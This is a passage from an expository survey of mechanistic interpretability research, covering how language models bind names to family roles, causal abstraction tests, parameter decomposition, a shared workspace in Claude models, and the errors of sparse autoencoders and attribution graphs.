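| The words in order | Alice | Undetermined |
| Two mother–daughter facts, linked by a shared name | Alice | Undetermined |
| Three roles joined by links, with a name attached to each role | Alice | Carol |

The models treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, which only the last hypothesis predicts. The first hypothesis fails because Eve's vectors came from a text in which her mother was Daisy, and this did not change the models' answers. It was still a natural guess, since models seem to store facts learned in training as attributes of their subjects. The second and third fail because the only name next to Carol is the remaining mention of Beth, and nothing connects that name to Eve. The models must already have marked both mentions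 of Beth as the same person before the researchers removed one. When asked for the name of Alice's daughter, the example model, Gemma 3 27B, divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names were attached to one role.

Qin and colleagues tested word order in two more ways. They swapped the position signals of Alice and Beth, and they added spaces before the text so they could record each name at the other's usual position. Neither change affected the answers much.

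### Adding a name and a role

The next question was how a name is attached to a role. The simplest possibility is addition:

a(name, role) ≈ (vector for the name) + (vector for the role).

If this is correct, moving a person from one role to another changes the vector by the same amount, whoever the person is. Qin and colleagues recorded the vector for Daisy as the first person in one family and as the last in another. Subtracting one vector from the other removes the part that represents Daisy and leaves the difference between the roles. When they added this difference to Alice's vectors and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged places in the family. The result held in most settings and models.

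The role vector could mean only "first person in this text" rather than "grandmother". The two texts about Daisy stated the same relations in the same order, so the first person mentioned was always the grandmother. If the vector marks only that order, the family relations would be stored separately, and the vector would be much like Feng and Steinhardt's tags. The word-order tests rule out a code for token positions, but not one for the order in which people first appear.

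### Links joined on demand

A model could work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother as soon as it reads the second sentence. It could do this by giving each person a position in a shared space and each relation a displacement, as in Rydel's networks. Alternatively, it could store only the two mother–daughter links and join them when a question requires it.

To distinguish these possibilities, Qin and colleagues used a second text that differed only in its first relation, making Alice and Carol sisters: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They then replaced the original text's vectors, from the start of the second relation through Carol's name, with those from the second text. If Carol's vectors contained her position relative to Alice, the model should now treat the two as sisters. If they contained only her link to Beth, the model should still treat Alice as Carol's grandmother.

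In most cases, Alice remained the grandmother, so the models seem to store links between pairs and join them later. The exceptions were mainly in family trees. When the researchers exchanged the two texts, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions about a mosaic as if Carol had kept her old position, and others about the same mosaic as if she had not. The transplant also disrupted its answer to a question about Beth and Carol, whose relation was identical in both texts. Stored positions would explain this, since Carol's old position would no longer fit Beth's. The model may therefore store both links and positions, and Qin and colleagues do not know what determines which it uses.

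### The keys and values that carry names

An attention head produces two shorter vectors, a key and a value, from the activation vector at each token. The key determines which later tokens retrieve information from that token, and the value is the information they retrieve. According to Qin and colleagues, answering "Who is Beth's mother?" takes three steps.

1. Find Beth's role from her name. This needs keys that contain names and values that contain roles.
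2. Follow the link from Beth's role to her mother's.
3. Find the name attached to the mother's role. This needs keys that contain roles and values that contain names.

Names should therefore matter in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones. To test this, the researchers erased information about names by replacing keys or values with their averages over 100 texts that had different names but the same relations. The models could still answer when names remained only in the earlier keys and later values, but failed when names remained only in the earlier values and later keys.

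The researchers then erased names from more keys and values, starting with those that seemed to matter least. In Gemma 3 27B, performance on questions asking for a name did not begin to decline markedly until only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, still carried names. These were spread over many layers. The averages preserve everything that does not depend on names, so the 1% covers only the connection between names and roles, and the links between roles may take up far more. At some stages, the model could also answer when the researchers reversed the test, restoring the erased names and erasing the rest, so the selected keys and values were sufficient but not necessary.

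The researchers replaced the selected values at Alice's token with the corresponding ones for Daisy, leaving the keys unchanged. The model then gave inconsistent answers. It answered "Daisy" when asked for Beth's mother, but still answered "Beth" when asked for Alice's daughter. For the first question, the model's last step is to retrieve a name from the edited values. For the second, it uses Alice's unedited key to find her role and then retrieves Beth's name.

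Yes-or-no questions gave a different pattern. To confirm that Beth's mother is Alice, the model can compare the roles of the two names in the question without retrieving a name from the text. Keeping 143 keys and only 16 values was enough to preserve most of the performance. Replacing the keys at Alice's token with Daisy's made the model accept Daisy as Beth's mother and Beth as Daisy's daughter.

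Qin and colleagues conclude that the models approximate a classical symbol-processing machine, although nobody built symbols into them. Their results are good evidence against the claim that networks cannot represent directed relations. They are weaker evidence against the broader view of Fodor and Pylyshyn, who accepted that a network might implement a symbolic system. The experiments also used only three entities at a time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results with long lists suggest that a model may need other mechanisms to distinguish twenty relatives.

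### Why addition is enough

The additive code seems to bring back the problem of the duck and the capybara. If a network adds everything into one vector, then

(Alice + mother) + (Beth + daughter) = (Beth + mother) + (Alice + daughter),

because both sides contain the same four vectors. The models avoid this because they never have to form the sum. "Alice + mother" is at one token and "Beth + daughter" is at another, and exchanging the roles changes both vectors. What binds Alice to the role of mother is that the two vectors share a token.

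The tokens thus work as slots, and Greff and colleagues count attention-based networks among the designs that use slots. A table of the tokens' vectors can also be treated as a tensor product in which each token's role vector is all zeros except for a single 1. The network keeps names separate, as a tensor product does, without multiplying name vectors by role vectors. For two names with vectors of 1,000 numbers each, it stores 2,000 numbers per layer instead of 100,000, though the total grows with the length of the text.

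Retrieval has to preserve this separation. If an attention head retrieving the mother's name takes all its information from Alice's token, it receives "Alice + mother" and can pass on the name. If it takes half from each token, it receives half of the ambiguous sum above. The code is additive, but reading it depends on selecting between tokens, which is nonlinear.

Addition would also fail if the model had to summarize both people at a single token, such as the full stop, and the model would then need one of the other codes. An attention head multiplies the information it copies by a matrix, and Wattenberg and Viégas note that this resembles their formula Ax + By. Two heads that copied the mother and the daughter through different matrices could therefore keep them distinguishable within one vector.

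### Reading a relation from single units

Suppose a sparse autoencoder had one perfect latent for each name and one for each role. A researcher who listed every latent active anywhere in the text about Alice and Beth would find "Alice", "Beth", "mother" and "daughter". The list would be identical if Beth were the mother. With only two people, recording which latents are active at the same token would show which one is the mother. With two mothers and two daughters, the researcher would also need to know which mother belongs to which daughter. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, this depends on whether the vectors at two different tokens contain matching tags, so no unit at either token can show it alone.

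The tags would be hard to recognize as features. A latent for "second pair" might be active for Bob and Thailand in one text and for a blue circle in another, so its strongest examples would have no common theme. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that such features may have no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs or outputs. Because mixtures of tags also work as tags, there may be no fixed set of directions for an autoencoder to find.

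Matrix codes would create the opposite problem, with too many units for one concept. If a layer stores a pair (x, y) as x + Ay, a good dictionary is likely to contain two latents for every concept, one for each position in the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. We don't yet know how common they are in real networks, but they could mislead someone trying to change a network's behaviour.

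In one hypothetical example, a layer applies a transformation A to information about the previous token and adds the result to the current one. If a direction v represents toxic language in the current word, Av then represents toxic language in the previous word. Someone who trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, usually a harmless word, might find only Av. The probe could predict toxic replies well, but subtracting Av might do little to prevent them if the network relies more on v when it chooses the next word.

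## Treating many parts as one component

Many of the parts described so far are groups. Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers with 28 neurons, Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the character count with ten latents, and language models link Alice to France through matching tags at two tokens. Researchers often treat such a group as one component with one function, because a diagram with six boxes is easier to follow than one with hundreds of neurons.

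Merging parts hides the differences between them, which is harmless only if nothing later in the network depends on those differences. The network's design is not enough to determine which parts belong together. For example, an attention head is a single part of the design, but Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads can be polysemantic, as neurons can.

### The merging condition

Suppose a group of parts holds the values h, and later steps compute a result F(h, r) from h and everything else they receive, r. A researcher wants to replace h with a shorter summary, s(h). This is valid if, for any two possible states h and h′ of the group,

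s(h) = s(h′) implies F(h, r) = F(h′, r) for every r.

In other words, internal states with the same summary must have the same effect on everything downstream.

For example, two parts might have the values (1, 4) on one input and (2, 3) on another, and we could summarize each state by its sum, 5. This summary is valid if the network only adds a third number, such as 10, because the result is 15 for both inputs. It fails if a later step depends on the product of the two values, which is 4 for the first input and 6 for the second.

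One way to repair the summary is to record the product as well as the sum, which loses only the order of the two values. Another is to limit the claim to certain inputs. If the first value is always 1, the product is the sum minus 1, so the sum is enough. But that description may fail if an input sets the first value to 2.

A whole stage of a network can meet the condition exactly. The later layers of a transformer depend on the earlier ones only through the activation vectors they receive, so we can treat all the earlier layers as one component and keep only these vectors. This summary is exact but not easy to understand, because the vectors contain thousands of numbers for each token.

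### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. In its main example, a network receives two pairs of shapes and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The test has five steps.

1. Write down the high-level model, which is a list of variables and a rule for computing each one. Here, A is true if the first pair matches, B is true if the second pair matches, and the answer is true if A equals B.
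2. Choose a mapping. It assigns each variable its own group of neurons, specifies which neuron values count as which value of the variable, and ignores the remaining neurons. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which four neurons stand for A and four others for B.
3. Perform an interchange intervention, which is another name for patching. Here, it copies the values of A's neurons from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input.
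4. Make the same change in the high-level model and compare the two answers.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and variables. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the answers agree.

Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so A is true, B is false, and the answer is "false". In the source input, the first pair is a square and a triangle, so A is false. If we put this value of A into the base run, neither pair counts as matching, and the network should answer "true".

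With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source. The handmade network gives the same answer as the high-level model on every combination, whether the test replaces A, B or both. A lower score would be harder to judge, because if a network solves the task, even a group of neurons with no effect on the answer would score about 56% as a candidate for A. Two random shapes match a third of the time, so A has the same value in a random base and source in five cases out of nine, and copying it should then leave the answer unchanged.

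Interventions can expose a bad merger that ordinary inputs do not. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It computes

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = (p + q + x₁ + x₂)/2.

Geiger and colleagues merge p and q into one yes-or-no variable, "x₁ is at least as large as x₂", and present this as a valid abstraction. Their high-level model outputs x₁ for "yes" and x₂ for "no", which is right for every ordinary input. But the merger fails a test in which p and q are copied from one run into another, because it discards the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. The inputs 3 and 1 give p = 2 and q = 0, while 5 and 1 give p = 4 and q = 0, and both count as "yes". Copying p and q from the second run into the first makes the network output (4 + 0 + 3 + 1)/2 = 4, while the high-level model still predicts 3.

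Requiring separate neurons for each variable is too strict if a network stores its variables along directions. Researchers therefore often transform the activation vector with a reversible map, swap part of the result, and undo the map. In distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation learned from examples. Geiger and colleagues report that they could not tell from the weights of a network trained on the shape task whether it used the algorithm, but that a learned rotation revealed variables that behaved like A and B.

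### When almost any algorithm fits

Geiger and colleagues do not want to limit the theory to rotations, because a network may store some variables nonlinearly. They would allow any reversible map and treat the choice of map as a hypothesis to test. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such map aligns any network with any algorithm, so the test is uninformative if every map is allowed. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activation vectors, and that the later layers can produce every possible output from some vector.

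Roughly, these assumptions let the map act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from its activation vector and assign the values the algorithm's variables should have. After an intervention, it can look up a vector that makes the later layers produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the test attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on untrained networks with random weights. On the shape task, nonlinear maps reached an interchange accuracy of over 80%. On randomly initialized language models, the maps reached 100% for the task of completing a sentence such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a drink to" with the right name. Like the random models, the smallest trained models in the study could not do this task, yet they also aligned with the algorithm for it.

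Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but the conclusion then depends on the linear representation hypothesis, and the test may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

Their own results suggest a partial reply. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, so a map's complexity may indicate how much of the computation the network itself has done. Researchers can also fit a map on some kinds of input and test it on others, since a lookup table would have no entries for the new inputs. The objection is weaker against experiments with very simple maps, such as Feng and Steinhardt's, which swapped tags by adding and subtracting one fixed vector.

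A different problem is that several descriptions can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also fit the same network, and one algorithm could fit different subspaces of it.

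For example, a network that detects when exactly one of a and b is true could compute "a or b, but not both". It could instead compute "a without b, or b without a". The outputs are identical, but the intermediate steps differ, so the two formulas are different claims about what the network does.

Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which could eliminate some candidates. Arguably, an explanation also does not have to be unique to be useful. If two descriptions correctly predict the effect of every change an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. This does not help someone who wants to know whether a network has a particular part for a concept, because only one of the descriptions may contain such a part.

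### Supernodes in attribution graphs

Researchers usually merge parts less formally than this. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, show how a language model arrives at its answer to one prompt. Each node is a latent, a token or an output, and each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. The latents come from a network that is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates the model's blocks of neurons. Even a simplified graph can contain too many latents to follow, so the researchers combine related ones into "supernodes", which resemble the groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues labelled "Texas" and "say Austin".

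Anthropic's researchers choose the groups by hand, mostly by judging which latents have similar meanings and play similar roles in the graph. They then test the groups by suppressing or strengthening them, as Arora and colleagues did.

Such tests can confirm that a group matters, but they do not fully test the merging condition. Suppose a "Texas" supernode contains one latent for places in Texas and one for Texan law. The first contributes to "Austin" with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of 0.2. If their activations are 4 and 1, the total activation is 5 and their combined contribution is 4.2. If they are 1 and 4, the total is still 5, but the contribution is 1.8. The total is a valid summary only if both latents have equal weights to everything downstream.

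Turning off the whole group would not reveal this difference. A stricter test would move activation from one latent to the other while keeping the total constant. The difference matters when someone uses the supernode to predict what the model will do with other prompts, but it hardly matters for a graph of a single prompt, which summarizes only one set of activations.

### Splitting the weights

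Parameter decomposition looks for components in a network's weights instead of its activations, because training stores everything the network learns in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach. It treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and looks for several lists of the same length that add up to it. Each of these lists is a parameter component, which ideally carries out one mechanism. A mechanism may involve many neurons and several dimensions, so the approach can handle the shapes that single directions cannot represent.

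Take a tiny layer whose weights have the rows (4, −2) and (2, 2). They are the sum of two components:

- A, with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2)
- B, with the rows (3, −3) and (0, 0)

For the input (1, 1), A outputs (2, 4) and B outputs (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), A outputs (0, 0) and B outputs (6, 0). Each input needs only one component, so removing the other doesn't change the output. The components still share individual weights, since the 4 in the top left is 1 from A plus 3 from B. Splitting each weight in half would also give two lists with the right sum, but both inputs would then need both lists.

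*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) gives four requirements for a decomposition.

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. For any input, removing any combination of inactive components leaves the output unchanged.
3. Each component is as simple as possible.
4. Each input activates as few components as possible.

The words "any combination" prevent two components that do the same job from both counting as inactive, because removing them together would change the output.

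The original method used a lot of memory because every component was as long as the full list of weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which read along one direction and write along another, as A and B do. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, storing such a piece takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also explains that the original method selected a set number of components with the largest estimated contributions, while the newer one learns to predict which pieces matter for each input.

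A rank-one piece belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers consists of several pieces. This brings back the problem of deciding which pieces belong together. The requirements can also conflict, because merging mechanisms that often work together reduces the number of active components but makes the merged component more complex. The balance between few active components and simplicity may affect what the method finds, much as sparsity affects what a dictionary contains.

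After early work on toy models, researchers applied parameter decomposition to a transformer with 28 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Llama 3.1 8B is nearly 300 times larger. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reduces the computation needed by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen dataset. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a newer version, adversarial parameter decomposition, which also looks for the smallest set of components that is necessary and sufficient for the output on each input.

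If the approach works for large models, it could answer Smith's objection that finding a feature doesn't explain how the network computes it. Unlike a latent, which shows that the network has detected something, a parameter component is supposed to be part of the calculation.

### A shared workspace

A much larger candidate for a single component is a store of information that many parts of a network share. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for one in Anthropic's Claude models. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain consists of many specialized processes that mostly work separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace they can all read. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models*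 (2026), contrasts a plan about where to go shopping, which people can describe, with the brain's adjustments to posture, which they cannot. The researchers take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

To find the workspace, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation vector affects the last layer's vectors at the same token and later ones. Hernandez and colleagues used the same kind of slope to map one relation. The workspace researchers averaged the slopes over 1,000 varied texts, which gave each layer one general map from its activation vectors to the model's output. From each map they derived a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the "spider" direction to an activation vector makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. They define the workspace as the set of vectors that can be made by adding a few of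 these directions, usually no more than 25, each with a non-negative strength.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the "ant" direction, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

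However, the directions might not be special, since other parts of the vectors could carry the same concepts. The researchers therefore estimated each concept's full vector without using the workspace directions, then split it into a workspace part and a remainder. The workspace part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance in the first test below and 10–15% in the second. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect.

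| Test | Workspace part | Remainder | Remainder, with the concept's workspace values held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model was told to think of (intended item among the top five outputs) | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions (intended answer is the top output) | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The experiment in the last column is close to a direct test of the merging condition, because it keeps the concept's workspace values fixed and changes the rest of its representation. The answers hardly changed, so the workspace summarizes the concept well for these tasks.

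The model does not need the workspace for every task. When the researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French", it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so the later layers must have received information about the language by another route. The model could also break lines at the right place without any numbers appearing in the workspace, although numbers did appear there when it had to report the character count.

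Removing the contents of the workspace had similarly uneven effects. The researchers removed the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

A shared workspace should also let different parts of the network use the same information. To test this, the researchers swapped one country for another in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps for months, animals and numbers. The swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 cases, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may process small numbers elsewhere, or the directions for number words may not match how it represents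 them.

The weights provide some evidence that does not depend on the model's answers. In the middle layers, blocks of neurons amplify workspace directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some attention heads also seem to specialize in copying these directions between tokens. When researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations, the model reported it 54% of the time. Removing the top 1% of such heads reduced this to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

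The researchers chose the directions for their effects on output words, so the link between the workspace and what the model reports is partly built into the method. The results on reasoning and on the weights are therefore more informative than that link. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it probably misses part of the workspace.

The comparison with the brain has limits too. The researchers found no clearly separate processors competing to enter the workspace, and information spreads through successive layers instead of recurrent loops. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the work by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. They discussed the work with one of Anthropic's researchers over several rounds, and the report changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary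 is a form of expert review, not an independent replication.

### The whole network as one box

A single process can have several valid descriptions at different levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Given 3, 2, 1, it swaps 3 with 2 and then 3 with 1, which leaves 2, 1, 3 after the first pass. The second pass swaps 2 with 1, which sorts the list. A shorter description leaves out the swaps and gives only the list after each pass. The shortest gives only the original list and the sorted one, so it fits any other sorting algorithm equally well.

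A network's shortest description likewise has two variables, the input and the output, and its rule is the function the network computes. It has no internal variables to intervene on, so the interchange test only compares outputs, and the description scores perfectly. The merging condition also holds, because no part of the network is left outside the merged component for the hidden differences to affect.

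Some explanation methods work only at this level. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs similar to a given one. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME gives the same explanation for two networks with identical behaviour, even if they differ inside.

In the better of Hinton's two runs, a single box labelled "names the right relatives" would be faithful to the family-tree network on all 104 facts, but it would not explain how the network finds the answers. The same box would also describe a table of 104 stored answers, which has no neurons for nationality or generation and could not have worked out the four facts that Hinton held back from training.

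## What a shorter description leaves out

Most simplified descriptions fall between a single box for the whole network and the full list of weights. They keep only part of the mechanism and get some outputs wrong. Researchers measure these losses in several ways, and a description can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Measuring the error

Researchers often report reconstruction error, the squared difference between an activation vector x and its simplified version x̂, as explained variance,

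1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where E is the average over inputs and x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

An error of a given size may change the model's predictions a lot or not at all, depending on whether later layers use the directions it affects. A second measure therefore replaces x with x̂ in the running model and records the rise in the model's prediction loss. For each token, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the substitution lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

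Papers often convert this rise into a share of loss recovered, using a model with the vector removed as the baseline. Suppose the loss is 2.5 normally, 2.7 with the substitute and 10 with the vector set to zero. The substitute recovers 7.3 of the 7.5 points, or 97%, yet the remaining rise of 0.2 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 18%.

Neither measure shows whether the description works the same way as the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match too. Interchange interventions, which make the same change in the network and in the description, can test for explanatory faithfulness.

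### Rare features and average error

Average loss can hide large errors on rare inputs. Suppose a description omits a feature that is active on one token in 10,000, and the probability of the correct answer on those tokens drops from 0.5 to 0.005. The loss rises by 4.6 on each of those tokens, but the average over all tokens rises by only 0.00046.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated a similar problem with artificial data. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them. The most common directions appeared in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, to match the data.

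All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. This is unsurprising because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, while the rarer half account for less than 1%. An autoencoder could therefore omit 1,600 features and lose almost no explained variance.

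Even when every feature was equally common, only TopK found most of them (99.9%). The other three types found almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance.

### Description length

If accuracy alone is a poor guide, we can also consider how long a description must be to reach a given accuracy. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activation vectors to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then the names and strengths of the active latents for each vector. Under the minimum description length principle, the best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits in total while keeping the error below a chosen limit.

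For L active latents out of D, with B bits for each strength, a vector takes at most about

L(B + log₂ D)

bits. A published dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. With 7 bits per strength, each vector takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the vector's 768 numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376. The comparison slightly favours the dictionary, which explains only 93% of the variance.

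A shorter code may require a larger dictionary. The table compares two dictionaries, assuming that they reconstruct GPT-2's vectors equally well and that each number in a direction also takes 7 bits.

| Latents in dictionary | Active latents | Bits to name them | Bits with strengths | Bits to send the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 50 | 700 | 1,050 | 88 million |
| 131,072 | 40 | 680 | 960 | 705 million |

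The larger dictionary saves 90 bits per vector, so it makes up for its extra size after about 6.9 million vectors. Autoencoders typically train on far more than that, which is why Ayonrinde and colleagues mostly ignore the dictionary's size. The size is harder to ignore for a person interpreting the dictionary, who has to work out what the extra 114,688 latents mean.

In the extreme case, every input gets its own latent. For a fixed collection of a million vectors, naming the right one takes only 20 bits, and no strength is needed. But the dictionary is then just a copy of the data, at 5,376 bits per entry, and it has no entry for a new input. Giving a latent to every possible text of 128 tokens would cover new inputs, but the name alone would take about 2,000 bits. That is already longer than the sparse code. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this case, which does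 not follow from their formula.)

A test of the principle on images of handwritten digits compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments, and wide dictionaries with few active latents learned shapes close to whole digits from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these two, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

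Minimising description length can also discourage composite latents that optimising for sparsity would encourage. Suppose "blue" and "square" each occur in 10% of inputs, independently. Coding each latent's on-or-off state separately takes 0.938 bits per input with two latents, and 0.954 with a third latent for blue squares. The third latent lengthens the code even though it reduces the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19. If blue and square occur together in 8% of inputs instead of 1%, the third latent shortens the code from 0.938 bits to 0.685.

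A short code is not necessarily an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file may not help anyone understand the data it compresses. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each latent separately, and can explain several active latents by combining their individual explanations. As the elephant example showed, a network may not divide into parts that can be understood separately.

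### Dark matter

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies what remains of an activation vector after subtracting the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. If this residual consisted only of features too rare for the dictionary to include, larger dictionaries should gradually capture it.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" studies the residual, the part of an activation vector that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It reports linear maps trained to predict the residual from the original activation vector in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variation, depending on the autoencoder. Linear predictions of the residual's squared length were more accurate, explaining 70–95% of the variation. So an activation vector contains much information about how badly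 an autoencoder will reconstruct it.

The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage was not the main reason the residual was predictable. If an autoencoder always returned 90% of the vector, the residual would be the other 10%, and a linear map could predict it perfectly. But that residual would point in the same direction as the original vector, and the predicted residual pointed in a substantially different direction. The researchers suggest that the autoencoders largely fail to learn some multidimensional parts of the activation space.

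As dictionaries grew, the total error fell, and a linear map could predict a smaller share of it. With the number of active latents fixed, the remaining nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and declined somewhat in other layers. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, adding latents will not remove the nonlinear error. Allowing more active latents per token does reduce it, but makes the description longer.

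Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the two parts of one residual to find out whether the nonlinear part contained unlearned features. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents were slightly less interpretable. This fits their view that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features, but a gap of five percentage points is modest evidence for a difference in kind. A slower encoder that searched for better combinations of latents reduced the total error by 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part.

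The nonlinear part is not harmless noise. Both parts increased the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers simplify by grouping latents into supernodes, include these residuals explicitly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first built a replacement model that uses latents in place of the original model's blocks of neurons. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer language model made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure does not apply to ordinary text.

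To study one prompt, the researchers take the difference between each block's real output and its reconstruction, and add it back as an "error node". They also hold attention patterns fixed. The corrected model's outputs then match the original's exactly, but these steps guarantee that match however good or bad the latents are. An error node has arrows leading out of it and none leading in, so a researcher who follows an explanation back to one cannot trace it any further.

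The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from latents instead of errors. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt through latents alone. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score was lower because a path with several steps can pass through an error at any of them.

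Pruning the graph to make it readable loses more. In a graph about completing an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

The interventions also showed that the corrected model and the original differ in mechanism. When the researchers made matching changes in both, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the effects differed more in size with larger dictionaries. Still, a graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another was a useful guide to the effect of removing the first on the second (a rank correlation of 0.72).

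The graphs leave out some mechanisms entirely. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph showed that the answer came from the token "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention. The graphs also omit inactive latents, even though a model may answer a question because a "can't answer" latent has been suppressed.

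In some cases, the errors leave nearly everything unexplained. The researchers scrambled the spelling and capitals in a request for password-stealing software, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues note that the prompt is unlike ordinary text, which probably explains why the latents described it so badly.

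### Compact proofs

One can try to prove a limit on a description's error instead of estimating it from examples. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with an argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

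Each network's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. The table shows the average guarantees for proofs that rely to different degrees on understanding this simple mechanism.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
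| Separate the network's paths and check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of the mechanism to avoid checking so many combinations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick based on those details | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

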